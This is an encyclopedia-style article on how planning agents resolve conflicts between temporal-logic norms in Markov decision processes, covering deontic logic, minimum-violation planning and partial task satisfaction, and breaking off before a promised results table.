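# Norm conflict resolution for agents in Markov decision processes

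## Rules, uncertain outcomes and choices in which every option may break a rule

Norm conflict resolution is the problem of deciding what an artificial agent, such as a delivery robot or a self-driving car, should do when it cannot keep all the rules that apply to it. These rules, called norms, are obligations and prohibitions like "arrive by noon" or "do not hit anyone". Some researchers write each norm as a formula of temporal logic, a language for statements about how events unfold over time. They model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choice under uncertainty. A program can then compute how likely each way of behaving is to break each norm, and weigh both that likelihood and how much the breach matters.

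The approach combines two older traditions, logics of obligation and learning from rewards, because each does badly on its own. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) criticize logics of obligation for typically assuming that the outcome of an action is certain. Agents that learn from rewards can handle uncertain outcomes, but their policies contain no explicit norms, so the policies can't show which norms were at stake or justify a choice to someone who objects to it.

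### A robot with three norms

A hospital robot has to bring medicine to a patient. Three norms apply to it: do not strike a person, deliver by the deadline, and stay out of the quiet ward. Each norm has a weight that reflects its importance. The penalty is 500 for striking a person, 10 for a late delivery, and 1 for each time step inside the ward. The robot can drive through the ward, take a crowded corridor around it, or wait.

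| Option | Steps in the quiet ward (1 each) | Probability of striking a person (500) | Delivery (10 if late) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet route | 6 | 0.0001 | on time |
| Crowded route | 0 | 0.01 | on time |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | certainly late |

A collision does not delay the delivery, and a penalty counts the same whether it falls early or late. Every option breaks a rule or may break one. The best option depends on how one scores a breach and how one weighs small chances of serious harm.

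### What a clash does to the logic of obligation

Kasenberg and Scheutz take their definition of a norm conflict from the logician Lou Goble. Two things conflict when each is obligatory and they are not possible together:

$$\text{Conflict}(\phi,\psi) \;\leftrightarrow\; \mathbf{O}\phi \,\wedge\, \mathbf{O}\psi \,\wedge\, \neg\Diamond(\phi\wedge\psi)$$

Here $\mathbf{O}$ means "it is obligatory that" and $\Diamond$ means "it is possible that". Such conflicts look common, as Goble remarks in *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009), but they are impossible in standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of obligation. One of its axioms is that if something is obligatory, its opposite is not. Someone who has promised one friend to meet Jones and another friend not to has both obligations, which contradicts the axiom.

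Deleting the axiom does not help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces the remaining trouble to principles that look harmless. The derivation is short:

1. Meeting Jones is obligatory, and not meeting Jones is obligatory.
2. If two things are each obligatory, so is doing both. It is therefore obligatory to meet Jones and not meet him.
3. A contradiction logically implies every statement, for instance that the speaker robs a bank.
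4. Whatever follows logically from something obligatory is itself obligatory. So the speaker ought to rob a bank.

Logicians call this deontic or normative explosion, where a single conflict between norms makes everything obligatory. An artificial agent that infers its duties this way then gets no guidance from them.

The robot's conflicts are slightly different. If the hospital closes the crowded corridor, the floor plan prevents the robot from both delivering on time and staying out of the ward, even though doing both is logically possible. This conflict is consistent in standard deontic logic unless we add the principle that "ought" implies "can". The two obligations combine into an obligation to do both, so the principle implies that the robot can do both, and the contradiction returns because it can't.

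One can repair this by giving up the principle that obligations combine, the principle that whatever follows from an obligation is also obligatory, or the rule that a contradiction implies everything. Each repair also blocks sound inferences. In the encyclopedia's example, the person with the two promises about Jones also ought to visit Tom and, if visiting Tom, to hand him a letter. The letter has nothing to do with Jones, but under all three repairs it no longer follows that the person ought to hand it over. Newer "adaptive" logics do better by withdrawing a principle only where the obligations actually conflict.

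Even a logic that prevents conflicting obligations from making everything obligatory does not tell the agent which obligation to follow. A parent with a lunch appointment and a choking child can easily choose because one obligation overrides the other. Kasenberg and Scheutz add such a ranking separately, so that when two obligations conflict and one is stronger, breaking the weaker one becomes permissible. They use numerical weights for cases the ranking does not cover. They then stop trying to derive duties from axioms and instead compute the best the agent can do in its situation.

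### Permissions, and duties that begin with a breach

A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, but permission is harder to define. In standard deontic logic, an act is permitted if it is not prohibited. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from explicit permission. For example, a sign that allows parking gives a driver evidence that there is no ban, whereas a street with no sign only provides no evidence of one. Explicit permissions can also conflict with other norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a tool by Aires and colleagues that searches contracts for three categories of conflict, two of which are permission against prohibition and permission against obligation.

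The planning work mostly leaves out permissions. Kasenberg and Scheutz write each norm as a temporal formula with no symbol for obligation and treat it as implicitly obligatory. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, objects that this leaves no natural way to state an explicit permission or a duty that depends on another duty. It also leaves out "counts-as" rules, such as a rule that opening a certain file counts as violating a patient's privacy. The objection is fair, but it matters little for the hospital robot because its three norms are simply requirements on what happens.

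A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only once another obligation has been broken. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave the classic example in 1963. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and it ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them, which is the contrary-to-duty obligation. He does not go. These statements can all be true together, but the obvious translation into standard deontic logic yields both a duty to tell the neighbours and a duty not to. Another example forbids killing but adds that whoever kills must kill gently. Killing gently is still killing, so the murderer seems to have an obligation to kill. Soldà and colleagues allow this obligation to coexist with the prohibition, provided the agent has already violated one of them.

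Such duties are common when agents act and outcomes are uncertain. Neufeld tests them in a game in which a merchant crosses a map to reach a market. The merchant must not enter dangerous areas, and if bandits attack it in one, it must negotiate by giving up its goods. The map forces it through one dangerous area. The right behaviour is to surrender the goods there and still avoid another dangerous area farther on, even though crossing it would bring a higher reward. Neufeld uses the term "normative deadlock" for a state in which every available action violates a norm. An agent that treats compliance as all or nothing has no reason to behave well once it is in such a state.

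### States, actions and expected cost

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a probability for every transition. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A labelled MDP adds a function $\mathcal{L}$ that attaches to each state the set of basic facts true in it, such as *struck*, *ward* or *delivered*. The norms refer only to these labels, so a norm written for one building can be reused in another.

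A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind fixes one action for each state, while others randomise or take the whole history into account. History matters for norms, as when the hospital adds a contrary-to-duty rule that the robot must call a nurse after a collision. Two robots in the same spot can then have different obligations because one of them hit somebody on the way.

If the step at time $t$ incurs a cost $c_t$, the expected cost of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s$ is the average total over all the ways events may turn out:

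$$C^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later costs when it is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cost of 10 five steps from now counts as about 5.9. Discounting keeps the total cost finite even over infinitely many steps, but it also makes an injury count for less the later it happens, which is odd for a norm against injuring people. The hospital example doesn't need discounting because the errand ends, so it uses $\gamma = 1$.

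A one-in-fifty chance of a cost of 100 has an expected cost of 2, the same as a certain cost of 2. A planner that minimises expected cost is therefore indifferent between them, although many people would prefer one to the other.

### Norms as statements about sequences

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, extends ordinary logic with operators for time:

- $\mathbf{X}\,p$: $p$ holds at the next step.
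- $\mathbf{F}\,p$: $p$ holds now or at some later step ("eventually").
- $\mathbf{G}\,p$: $p$ holds now and at every later step ("always").
- $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$: $q$ holds at some point, and $p$ holds at every step before it ("until").

The robot's norm against collisions becomes $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{struck}$, and the ward norm becomes $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{ward}$. The delivery norm becomes $\mathbf{G}(\textit{deadline}\rightarrow\textit{delivered})$, where *deadline* is true from the moment time is up and *delivered* is true from the moment the medicine arrives.

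LTL was originally defined for infinite sequences. Errands are finite, and a variant called LTLf uses the same syntax for sequences that end. Some formulas change meaning as a result, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. On an infinite sequence, $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,p$ means that $p$ keeps recurring forever, and $\mathbf{F}\mathbf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ eventually holds for good. On a finite sequence, both mean only that $p$ holds at the last step. If an engineer writes "keep returning to the charging dock" as $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,\textit{docked}$ and passes it to an LTLf planner, the robot will only have to finish its run on the dock.

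Formulas over infinite sequences differ in whether a finite stretch of events can establish that they are satisfied or violated. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) gives the standard definitions. A bad prefix is a finite stretch of events after which no continuation can satisfy the formula, and a good prefix is one after which every continuation does. A formula is a safety formula if every sequence that violates it has a bad prefix, and co-safe if every sequence that satisfies it has a good prefix. All three of the robot's norms are safety formulas, because any violation is definite at some moment. The bare goal $\mathbf{F}\,\textit{delivered}$ is co-safe because it is satisfied once the medicine arrives, but without a deadline, no delay, however long, proves that the medicine will never come. The recurring visit to the dock is neither a safety formula nor co-safe.

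Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, use both kinds for a shopping robot. Its goal is to leave the store holding an object, $\mathbf{F}(\textit{leftStore}\wedge\textit{holding})$, which is co-safe. Its ban on shoplifting is the safety formula $\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\textit{leftStore}\wedge\textit{holding}\wedge\neg\textit{bought})$. (Their paper prints the general definitions of "safe" and "co-safe" the wrong way round, though its examples and automata follow the standard usage.)

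### From a formula to a product MDP

A planner needs the status of each norm as part of the state, and an automaton can track it. For $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{struck}$, the automaton needs only two states, *intact* and *broken*. It starts in *intact* and reads the labels of each MDP state as the robot enters it. If *struck* is among them, it moves to *broken*; otherwise it stays where it is. It never leaves *broken*, because no later action can undo a collision. The automaton for a co-safe formula is similar, with a final state for success.

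Now take the crowded route, cut down to four places. From the *door* the robot drives into the corridor, where it either makes *contact* with somebody (probability 0.01, label *struck*) or finds the way *clear* (probability 0.99). From either place it goes on to the *bedside*. Joining the MDP with the automaton means replacing each place by a pair, the place together with the status of the norm. Four places and two statuses make eight pairs. Three of them cannot occur. The robot cannot be in contact with its norm intact, for example, since the label breaks the norm on entry. The five that remain are connected like this:

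| From | To | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (door, intact) | (contact, broken) | 0.01 |
| (door, intact) | (clear, intact) | 0.99 |
| (contact, broken) | (bedside, broken) | 1 |
| (clear, intact) | (bedside, intact) | 1 |

The product MDP splits the original MDP's single bedside state into two pairs that record different pasts. The probability of violating the norm is now the probability of reaching a pair marked *broken*, here 0.01, and a planner can put the penalty of 500 on the transition to that pair. A policy that picks one action per pair can also choose different actions depending on whether the robot still has to get someone a nurse, without storing the whole history.

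In general, let $\delta$ be the automaton's transition rule and $q$ its current state. When action $a$ takes the world from $s$ to $s'$, the automaton reads the labels of $s'$, and the product moves

$$(s,q)\;\xrightarrow{\;a\;}\;\big(s',\,\delta(q,\mathcal{L}(s'))\big)\quad\text{with probability } T(s,a,s').$$

Any other pairing of $s'$ with an automaton state has probability zero.

The environment determines the probability of each outcome, and the automaton records how that outcome affects the norm's status. With several norms, each state includes one status per norm, $(s,q_1,\dots,q_n)$, as in Kasenberg and colleagues' planner.

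Tracking ten norms with two statuses each can multiply the number of states by 1,024. A single complicated formula can add even more. De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* that translating an LTLf formula into a deterministic automaton can require a number of states doubly exponential in the formula's length. Norms as simple as the robot's stay far below that bound.

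A two-status automaton also loses information. Once the robot has entered the quiet ward, $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{ward}$ is permanently violated, and the automaton has the same status after one step inside as after six. The weight of 1 per step needs another mechanism that penalizes each step, such as the penalty that Kasenberg and Scheutz assign to suspending a norm.

### Why "satisfy everything with the highest probability" fails

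The obvious way to use the product MDP is to join all the norms with "and" into one formula and choose the policy most likely to satisfy it. This approach works well for a single formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz describe the method, which they take from Ding and colleagues (2011). It finds the regions of the product MDP in which the agent can remain forever while satisfying the formula, then solves a linear program for the policy most likely to reach one. De Giacomo and colleagues still follow the same outline in 2025, with more economical automata.

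Maximizing the probability of satisfying every norm gives the planner no guidance when the norms conflict. Suppose the crowded corridor is closed again. The quiet route has zero probability of satisfying all three norms because it enters the ward, and waiting has zero probability because the medicine arrives late. Tossing a coin to choose between them also has zero probability, as does driving through the ward and deliberately ramming everyone in it. Since every policy ties at zero, the planner has no grounds for preferring one to another.

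With the corridor open, the criterion does return an answer, but a poorly grounded one. It selects the crowded route because that route satisfies the whole conjunction with probability 0.99, while the other two options have probability zero. It would select the same route even if the norm against striking people had a weight of five million, since the calculation doesn't use the weights. The planner counts one step in the quiet ward and one injured patient equally, as failures to satisfy the conjunction.

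The open corridor also shows a limit of the logician's definition of conflict. The three norms do not conflict under that definition, because the robot could keep all of them in some possible course of events. But the robot can choose only a policy, not the course of events, and every available policy either is certain to break a norm or risks breaking one.

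## Planning to break the least important rules when outcomes are certain, 2010 to 2015

Around 2010, a typical robot planner that received a temporal-logic specification either found a plan that satisfied it or reported failure. Reporting failure doesn't help a self-driving car that is stuck behind a parked van and only needs to cross into the other lane for a moment. Several groups looked for better alternatives, mostly in worlds where every action has a single known result. The model of such a world is a transition system, a map of labelled states with arrows for the robot's possible moves, and a plan is a path along the arrows.

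One response was to change the specification. *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (2014) searches for the smallest relaxation of the specification's automaton that some path of the robot can satisfy. Relaxing the automaton means dropping conditions from its transitions, which gives the user a weaker rule. Jana Tůmová, Luis Reyes Castro, Sertac Karaman, Emilio Frazzoli and Daniela Rus instead kept the rules unchanged and looked for the plan that violates them least.

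### A reward for each satisfied formula

Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, attach a reward to each formula $\phi_i$. A path $\tau$ earns the rewards of all the formulas it satisfies:

$$\mathrm{Rew}(\tau)=\sum_{i\,:\,\tau\models\phi_i}\mathrm{rew}(\phi_i)$$

The rewards can express trade-offs or a strict ranking. If three formulas have rewards of 4, 2 and 1, the first outweighs the other two together. Powers of two produce a strict ranking for any number of formulas.

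The simplest algorithm would try every subset of the formulas and keep the best one that some path satisfies, which takes up to $2^n$ searches for $n$ formulas. Tůmová and colleagues need only one search because they build a single automaton with a layer for each formula. A run collects a formula's reward when it enters that formula's layer, and it can leave the layer only after meeting the formula's acceptance condition. It can also skip the layer and forgo the reward. The planner then looks for a cycle that the robot can repeat forever and that collects as much reward as possible.

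They tested the method on a simulated military rescue with eight formulas, where brute force could have needed 256 searches. Three captured units were worth 10 each, two rules about the order of pick-ups were worth 10 each, and bringing each of three vehicles home was worth 1. The planner sacrificed one aircraft, rescued two units and returned with the other two vehicles. (The paper puts the total reward at 32 and Tůmová's thesis puts it at 22 for the same plan. The listed rewards seem to add up to 42.)

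This scoring has the same drawback as the two-status automaton for the ward norm. After the hospital robot's first step into the quiet ward, further steps add no penalty.

### Skipping a step at a price

In a companion paper, *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (2013), Tůmová, Hall, Karaman, Frazzoli and Rus plan for a robot that must reach a goal. Among the plans that reach it, their algorithm looks for one that breaks only the lowest-priority rules, and for the shortest time. Tůmová's doctoral thesis, *Quantitative Formal Methods for High-level Robot Path Planning* (2013), gives the full construction.

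The measure, called the level of unsafety, is the smallest number of steps one would have to erase from a path $r$ to make it obey a rule $\psi$, multiplied by the rule's weight $w_\psi$:

$$\lambda(r,\psi)=w_\psi\cdot\min\{\,|I| \;:\; r \text{ with the steps in } I \text{ erased satisfies } \psi\,\}$$

In Tůmová's example, a robot visits regions A, D, C, E, C and B in that order. The rule "never enter C" has weight 1, and satisfying it requires erasing both visits to C, so the level is 2. The rule "visit D only after E" has weight 3, and satisfying it requires erasing only the visit to D, so the level is 3.

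A small change to the automaton makes it compute this number. For the ward norm, $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{ward}$, the automaton without the *broken* status has a single state and no move when it reads *ward*. Tůmová adds a loop to every state that accepts any set of labels, leaves the state unchanged and carries a penalty equal to the rule's weight. The original moves carry no penalty. When the robot enters a ward cell, the automaton can take the loop, add a penalty of 1 and continue as if that step had not happened. The robot still drives through the ward, because the skip only affects what the automaton reads.

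Suppose the crowded corridor is closed and the hospital robot has two routes to the bedside. It can go straight through the ward, or it can cut across one corner of the ward, follow a hallway, and cut across another corner.

| Route | Cells in order, with the price of each | Total price | Moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | hall 0, ward 1, ward 1, ward 1, bedside 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Corners | hall 0, ward 1, hall 0, hall 0, ward 1, bedside 0 | 2 | 5 |

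Each route is a path through the product of the map and the automaton, and the penalties along it add up to its level of unsafety. Finding the least-violating plan is therefore a shortest-path problem, which Tůmová solves with Dijkstra's algorithm. The algorithm compares levels of unsafety first and uses distance only to break ties, so it chooses the corner route even though that route is one move longer.

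When there are several rules, the user sorts them into priority classes. Levels of unsafety add up within a class, so a plan can accept more unsafety under one rule to reduce it under another. Priority between classes is lexicographic, so no improvement in a lower class makes up for a loss in a higher one. The product carries one total per class, and Dijkstra's algorithm compares these totals from the highest class down.

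### Simulated roads and a golf cart

Tůmová tested the planner on a grid of 240 cells with three parallel roads and a sidewalk. Rules about the sidewalk ranked above rules about driving in the wrong direction. These are the results for four of the six arrangements of obstacles:

| Obstacles | Sidewalk rules | Direction rules | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| On two of the three roads | 0 | 0 | 30 |
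| On all three roads | 0 | 4 | 22 |
| No way past except by the sidewalk | 3 | 1 | 32 |

In the second arrangement, the car drives ten cells farther to avoid briefly driving in the wrong lane. It would have driven even a thousand cells farther, because distance matters only when comparing plans with equal violations. The product had 24,000 states in every case. Building it took about 8 minutes on a laptop, and the search took between 1 and 20 minutes.

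Counting erased steps can give odd results. One rule discourages weaving by requiring a car that returns from the wrong lane to stay in the right lane for at least four steps. If the car stays for only one, two or three steps before a longer spell in the wrong lane, the repair with the lowest penalty is to erase those steps. With a weight of 3 per step, the penalties are 3, 6 and 9, so the penalty rises as the car gets closer to the required four steps, then drops to zero when it reaches them.

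Counting steps also ignores how long each step lasts. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013) multiply the penalty for a skipped step by its duration, and plan for a car that moves continuously and has a limit on how sharply it can turn. Some violations, such as crossing a solid centre line, still carry a fixed penalty each time they occur. Their algorithm draws random positions, connects them by drivable curves and extends the product as it goes. They prove that its plan converges to the best one as the number of samples grows.

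In one simulation with rules on sidewalks, direction and lane changes, the plan after 60 seconds of computing had a level of unsafety of 28.3, all in the lowest class. After 120 seconds the level had fallen to 1.6, but the drive was much longer. In another simulation, the car had to pass two obstacles, and at first it returned to its own lane between them. When the planner included a rule against changing lanes, the car stayed out of its lane until it had passed both. This route had a level of unsafety of 84.1, compared with 87.4 for the weaving route under the same rules.

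Reyes Castro and colleagues also ran the planner on an autonomous golf cart on the campus of the National University of Singapore. At about 10 km/h, the cart moved into the oncoming lane to overtake a stalled car and then returned to its own lane. This is good evidence that the method is fast enough for a slow vehicle. Researchers later refined how planners for road vehicles measure the size and length of a violation.

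### Changing the facts instead of skipping the step

Erasing steps works for rules about what the robot must not do, but it cannot repair a plan that omits a required event, because it adds nothing to the plan. The safety-rule planners avoid this problem by requiring the robot to reach the goal and assuming that it can.

Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues (2015), in *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost*, drop that assumption. In their first example, a robot is told to stay off the carpets until it reaches the slippers, $\neg\textit{carpet}\;\mathbf{U}\;\textit{slippers}$, but has to cross a carpet to get there. The user assigns a cost to each basic fact, here 1 for *carpet* and 10 for *slippers*. The planner then computes the lowest cost of editing the facts along the robot's path to make the formula true.

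Let $\sigma$ be the set of facts true at some step and $\tau$ the set that a satisfying path would have there. The cost of replacing one by the other is the total cost $c(p)$ of the facts on which they differ:

$$\eta(\sigma,\tau)=\sum_{p\,\in\,\sigma\,\triangle\,\tau}c(p)$$

Here $\sigma\,\triangle\,\tau$ contains the facts that are in one set but not the other. A second version takes the largest cost instead of the sum, for facts that depend on each other. The distance to satisfaction of a path $\sigma_1\dots\sigma_k$ is the cheapest edit that turns it into a satisfying path of the same length:

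$$d(\sigma_1\dots\sigma_k,\phi)=\min_{\tau_1\dots\tau_k\,\models\,\phi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta(\sigma_i,\tau_i)$$

Crossing one carpet to reach the slippers requires deleting *carpet* once, which carries a penalty of 1. Staying put requires pretending that the robot found the slippers, which carries a penalty of 10. The robot therefore crosses the carpet.

The computation again uses a weighted automaton. It has the same states as the original, but each transition pairs the facts the robot encounters with the facts the automaton reads in their place, and is weighted by the difference between them. A shortest path through the product gives a high-level plan, and a second planner turns it into a drivable trajectory. Lahijanian and colleagues point out that the high-level search takes polynomial time, whereas revising a specification is generally NP-hard.

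In tests, the planner controlled a simulated car-like robot in an office with five regions, $p_0$ to $p_4$. Closed doors blocked $p_0$ and $p_1$, and skipping them carried penalties of 1 and 3, respectively. When told to visit all five regions in order, the robot visited the other three, at a distance of 4. When told to visit either $p_1$ and then $p_3$, or $p_0$ and then $p_4$, it went only to $p_4$, at a distance of 1, because pretending to have visited $p_0$ carried a smaller penalty than pretending to have visited $p_1$. Planning took between 2.4 and 4.1 seconds on average over 50 runs. When the robot had to discover the closed doors with a range sensor and replan, the total rose to between 7.7 and 23.2 seconds.

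A third test, in which obstacles also blocked the corridors, shows a limitation of the approach. The specification forbade the robot to cross $p_3$ before it had visited $p_2$, but one way of completing the task required a visit to $p_3$ later. Because the fact $p_3$ has a single cost of 2, crossing it too early and never visiting it count as equally bad. In the hospital, *ward* would likewise have one cost even if one norm banned the robot from the ward at night and another required it to inspect the ward by day. Tůmová attaches weights to rules instead, so these two norms could have different weights.

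### The same two routes under both measures

The hospital's task and its ward norm combine into one formula, $\neg\textit{ward}\;\mathbf{U}\;\textit{delivered}$. Suppose *ward* has a cost of 1 and *delivered* has a cost of 10. Lahijanian and colleagues record a set of facts only when it differs from the previous one, so an unbroken stay in the ward counts as a single entry, however long it lasts.

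| Route | Level of unsafety | Facts after merging repeats | Distance to satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 3 | none, *ward*, *delivered* | 1 |
| Corners | 2 | none, *ward*, none, *ward*, *delivered* | 2 |

The two measures rank the routes in opposite orders. Counting steps favours the corners because the robot spends less time in the ward, while counting entries favours the straight route because the robot goes in only once. The right measure depends on the reason for the norm, which neither formula includes, so the engineer has to account for it when choosing between them. Counting steps makes sense if the patients suffer from continuous noise, and counting entries makes sense if the robot wakes them each time it opens the door.

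This reversal comes from merging the repeats, and it does not always hold. The product graph that Lahijanian and colleagues define adds a penalty for every move into a labelled cell, so it matches their own measure only if each labelled region is a single cell. With three ward cells in a row, the graph would give the straight route a penalty of 3.

The measures can also differ without merging. In Tůmová's example of the robot that visits D before E, skipping has to remove the visit to D, for a penalty of 3. Editing facts also allows the visits to be treated as if E came first, and if the penalty for E is only 1, the whole violation has a penalty of 1. Kamale, Karyofylli and Vasile (2021), in *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications*, later combined deleting and substituting tasks in one framework, where the user specifies which changes are acceptable and the penalty for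 each, and a shortest-path search still finds the plan.

### When an action can lead to several states

All these planners treat the result of each action as certain. The map used by Lahijanian's robot may be wrong about which doors are closed, but the robot plans as if it were right and replans when it finds a mistake. The safety-rule planners and Lahijanian's produce plans that end, while the reward-based planner of 2013 allows plans that repeat forever.

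In another part of her thesis, Tůmová reports tests in which a real robot did not behave so predictably. It attempted each basic manoeuvre 50 times on a small road testbed and failed 3 times at left turns, once at right turns and 3 times at entering a location where it had to collect or deliver data. A failure put it in a state that its plan did not cover, and the method gave it no way to recover. If failures are independent, a route with ten left turns has only about a 54% chance of going as planned. Tůmová suggests modelling the robot as an MDP when one can estimate such failure rates.

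In an MDP, the robot chooses an action but the outcome is random, so a lowest-penalty path is no longer a plan. The crowded route includes a path from the door through the clear corridor to the bedside that violates no rules. A shortest-path search would therefore give the route a penalty of zero, even if the probability of striking a person were 0.5 instead of 0.01. Assuming the worst outcome doesn't help much, because the route then has a penalty of 500 however unlikely the collision is. The planner has to weight each outcome by its probability, and it needs an action for the state after a collision as well as for the intended one.

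Tůmová and colleagues cite a 1998 method by Courcoubetis and Yannakakis that maximises the rewards of several automata in an MDP, each weighted by its probability of being satisfied. The method takes time exponential in the size of the automata. *Maximally Satisfying LTL Action Planning* (Tůmová, Marzinotto and colleagues, 2014) allows for actions that may fail and demonstrates its planner on a small humanoid robot that walks and handles balls.

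Skipping is hard to plan for when outcomes are uncertain, because the level of unsafety is a minimum over a finished path. Suppose a car returns to the right lane for two steps and then swerves out again. If it stays out for one step, the smallest repair is to skip that step. If it stays out for three, the smallest repair is to skip the two steps in the right lane. When the length of the second spell depends on chance, nobody can tell which repair will be smaller while the car is still in the right lane. Kasenberg and Scheutz later dealt with this by having the agent choose at each step whether to suspend a norm, before it knows what will happen next.

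## Partly satisfied tasks under uncertainty, 2015 to 2026

A security robot has to look into every office on a floor, but some doors may be locked, and it finds out which ones only when it reaches them. After the first locked door, every policy has zero probability of completing the round, so the planner can't use that probability to choose between them. The hospital robot's planner had the same problem when the corridor was closed, but that conflict was known before the robot set off, whereas this one arises by chance during the round.

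Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2015), in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, deal with this by ranking three aims. Their method takes one task, written as a co-safe formula $\phi$, and a cost for each action, such as driving time. It first finds the highest probability of completing the task. Among the policies that reach this probability, it looks for the greatest expected progress, and among those that also achieve that progress, for the lowest expected cost:

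$$p^*=\max_{\pi}\Pr{}^{\pi}(\phi)$$

$$r^*=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[\text{progress}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr{}^{\pi}(\phi)\ge p^*$$

$$c^*=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[\text{cost}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr{}^{\pi}(\phi)\ge p^*,\ \ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[\text{progress}]\ge r^*$$

Pursuing only one of these aims can go wrong. A robot that only minimises time will make the task impossible as soon as it can, if that is quicker than completing it. A robot that only maximises progress may give up any chance of finishing in exchange for a high probability of nearly finishing.

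For the third aim, the counting of costs also has to stop somewhere, because a robot that can never finish would otherwise accumulate them forever. Lacerda and colleagues stop counting at the states from which no further progress is possible and delete the transitions out of them.

### Measuring progress on an automaton

Progress depends on how far the automaton is from an accepting state. Let $|\delta_{q,q'}|$ be the number of different sets of facts that move the automaton from state $q$ to state $q'$, and $|Q|$ the number of automaton states. The distance is

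$$d(q)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } q \text{ is accepting}\\[2pt] \min_{q'}\Big(d(q')+\dfrac{1}{|\delta_{q,q'}|}\Big) & \text{if the automaton can still reach acceptance}\\[2pt] |Q| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A step adds less distance when many sets of facts would trigger it, on the assumption that it is easier to bring about. The progress from $q$ to $q'$ is the drop in distance, $\max\{0,\,d(q)-d(q')\}$, provided the automaton cannot return from $q'$ to $q$. Without that condition, a robot could collect progress repeatedly by going round a loop.

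Lacerda and colleagues illustrate the measure with the formula $(\neg a\,\mathbf{U}\,b)\wedge(\neg a\,\mathbf{U}\,c)$. In the hospital, this could mean that the robot must visit patient B and patient C, and must stay out of the quiet ward, $a$, until it has seen both. Three facts give eight possible sets, and the automaton has five states:

| State | What has happened | Sets of facts that lead straight to acceptance | Distance |
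| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $q_0$ | no visit yet | 2 (those with both $b$ and $c$) | 1/2 |
| $q_1$ | visited B only | 4 (those with $c$) | 1/4 |
| $q_2$ | visited C only | 4 (those with $b$) | 1/4 |
| $q_3$ | visited both | accepting | 0 |
| $q_4$ | entered the ward too early | none | 5 |

The first two visits each add 1/4 to the progress. Entering the ward too early raises the distance to 5, but increases in distance don't count, so that step adds zero.

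The distance of 1/2 at $q_0$ assumes that the robot can see both patients at once, which takes one step with two suitable sets of facts. This may be impossible. If the patients are in different rooms, the robot has to go through $q_1$, which would give a distance of $1+1/4$. The measure does not account for this because it depends only on the automaton, not on the building.

### A patrol with doors that may be closed

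Lacerda and colleagues tried the method on a model of an office floor with six rooms. The robot had to visit three of them without first stopping at a spot where it would block a fire exit. Each door was open with probability 0.9, and the robot had to go up to a door to see whether it was open. One move along the corridor had a 0.2 probability of ending at the fire exit.

The policy avoids that move by taking a slower detour. It completes the task with probability 0.729, which is $0.9^3$, the probability that all three doors are open. Taking the risky move once before finishing would have lowered this to about 0.58. When the robot finds a closed door, it goes on to the nearest unvisited room. The expected time is 11.8 minutes overall, 13.8 for successful runs and 6.42 for failed ones, which are shorter because the robot has fewer rooms to drive to.

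Computing the policy took about nine minutes, nearly all of it for the second and third aims. That is slow for one floor, partly because the model has 10,206 states, as its states must include whether each door is open, closed or still unknown.

Working through the formula for this task gives distances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 0 after zero, one, two and three visits, so the first room visited adds twice as much progress as either of the others. Suppose the robot finds one room closed and can either visit one other room for certain or take an even chance of visiting two or none. Both options average one room, but the planner chooses the certain visit because it gives a progress of 1/4, against an expected 3/16 for the gamble. An engineer might agree with that choice, but it results from how many sets of facts contain each combination of rooms, not from a deliberate design decision.

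### Trading risk for a lower cost

With the probability of finishing ranked first, a robot takes any detour, however long, that makes success slightly more likely. Guo and Zavlanos (2017), in *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints*, let the user accept some risk instead. Their tasks may go on forever, as patrols do, so they minimise the average cost per step in the long run, while the probability of violating the task stays at or below a limit $\gamma$:

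$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 1-\Pr{}^{\pi}(\phi)\le\gamma$$

In one simulation, a robot had to visit three bases in order, avoid obstacles and stay at the last base. Two cells each had a 0.7 probability of containing an obstacle. For this task the planner also minimised the total cost of getting to the end. Guo and Zavlanos ran 1,000 simulations for each limit:

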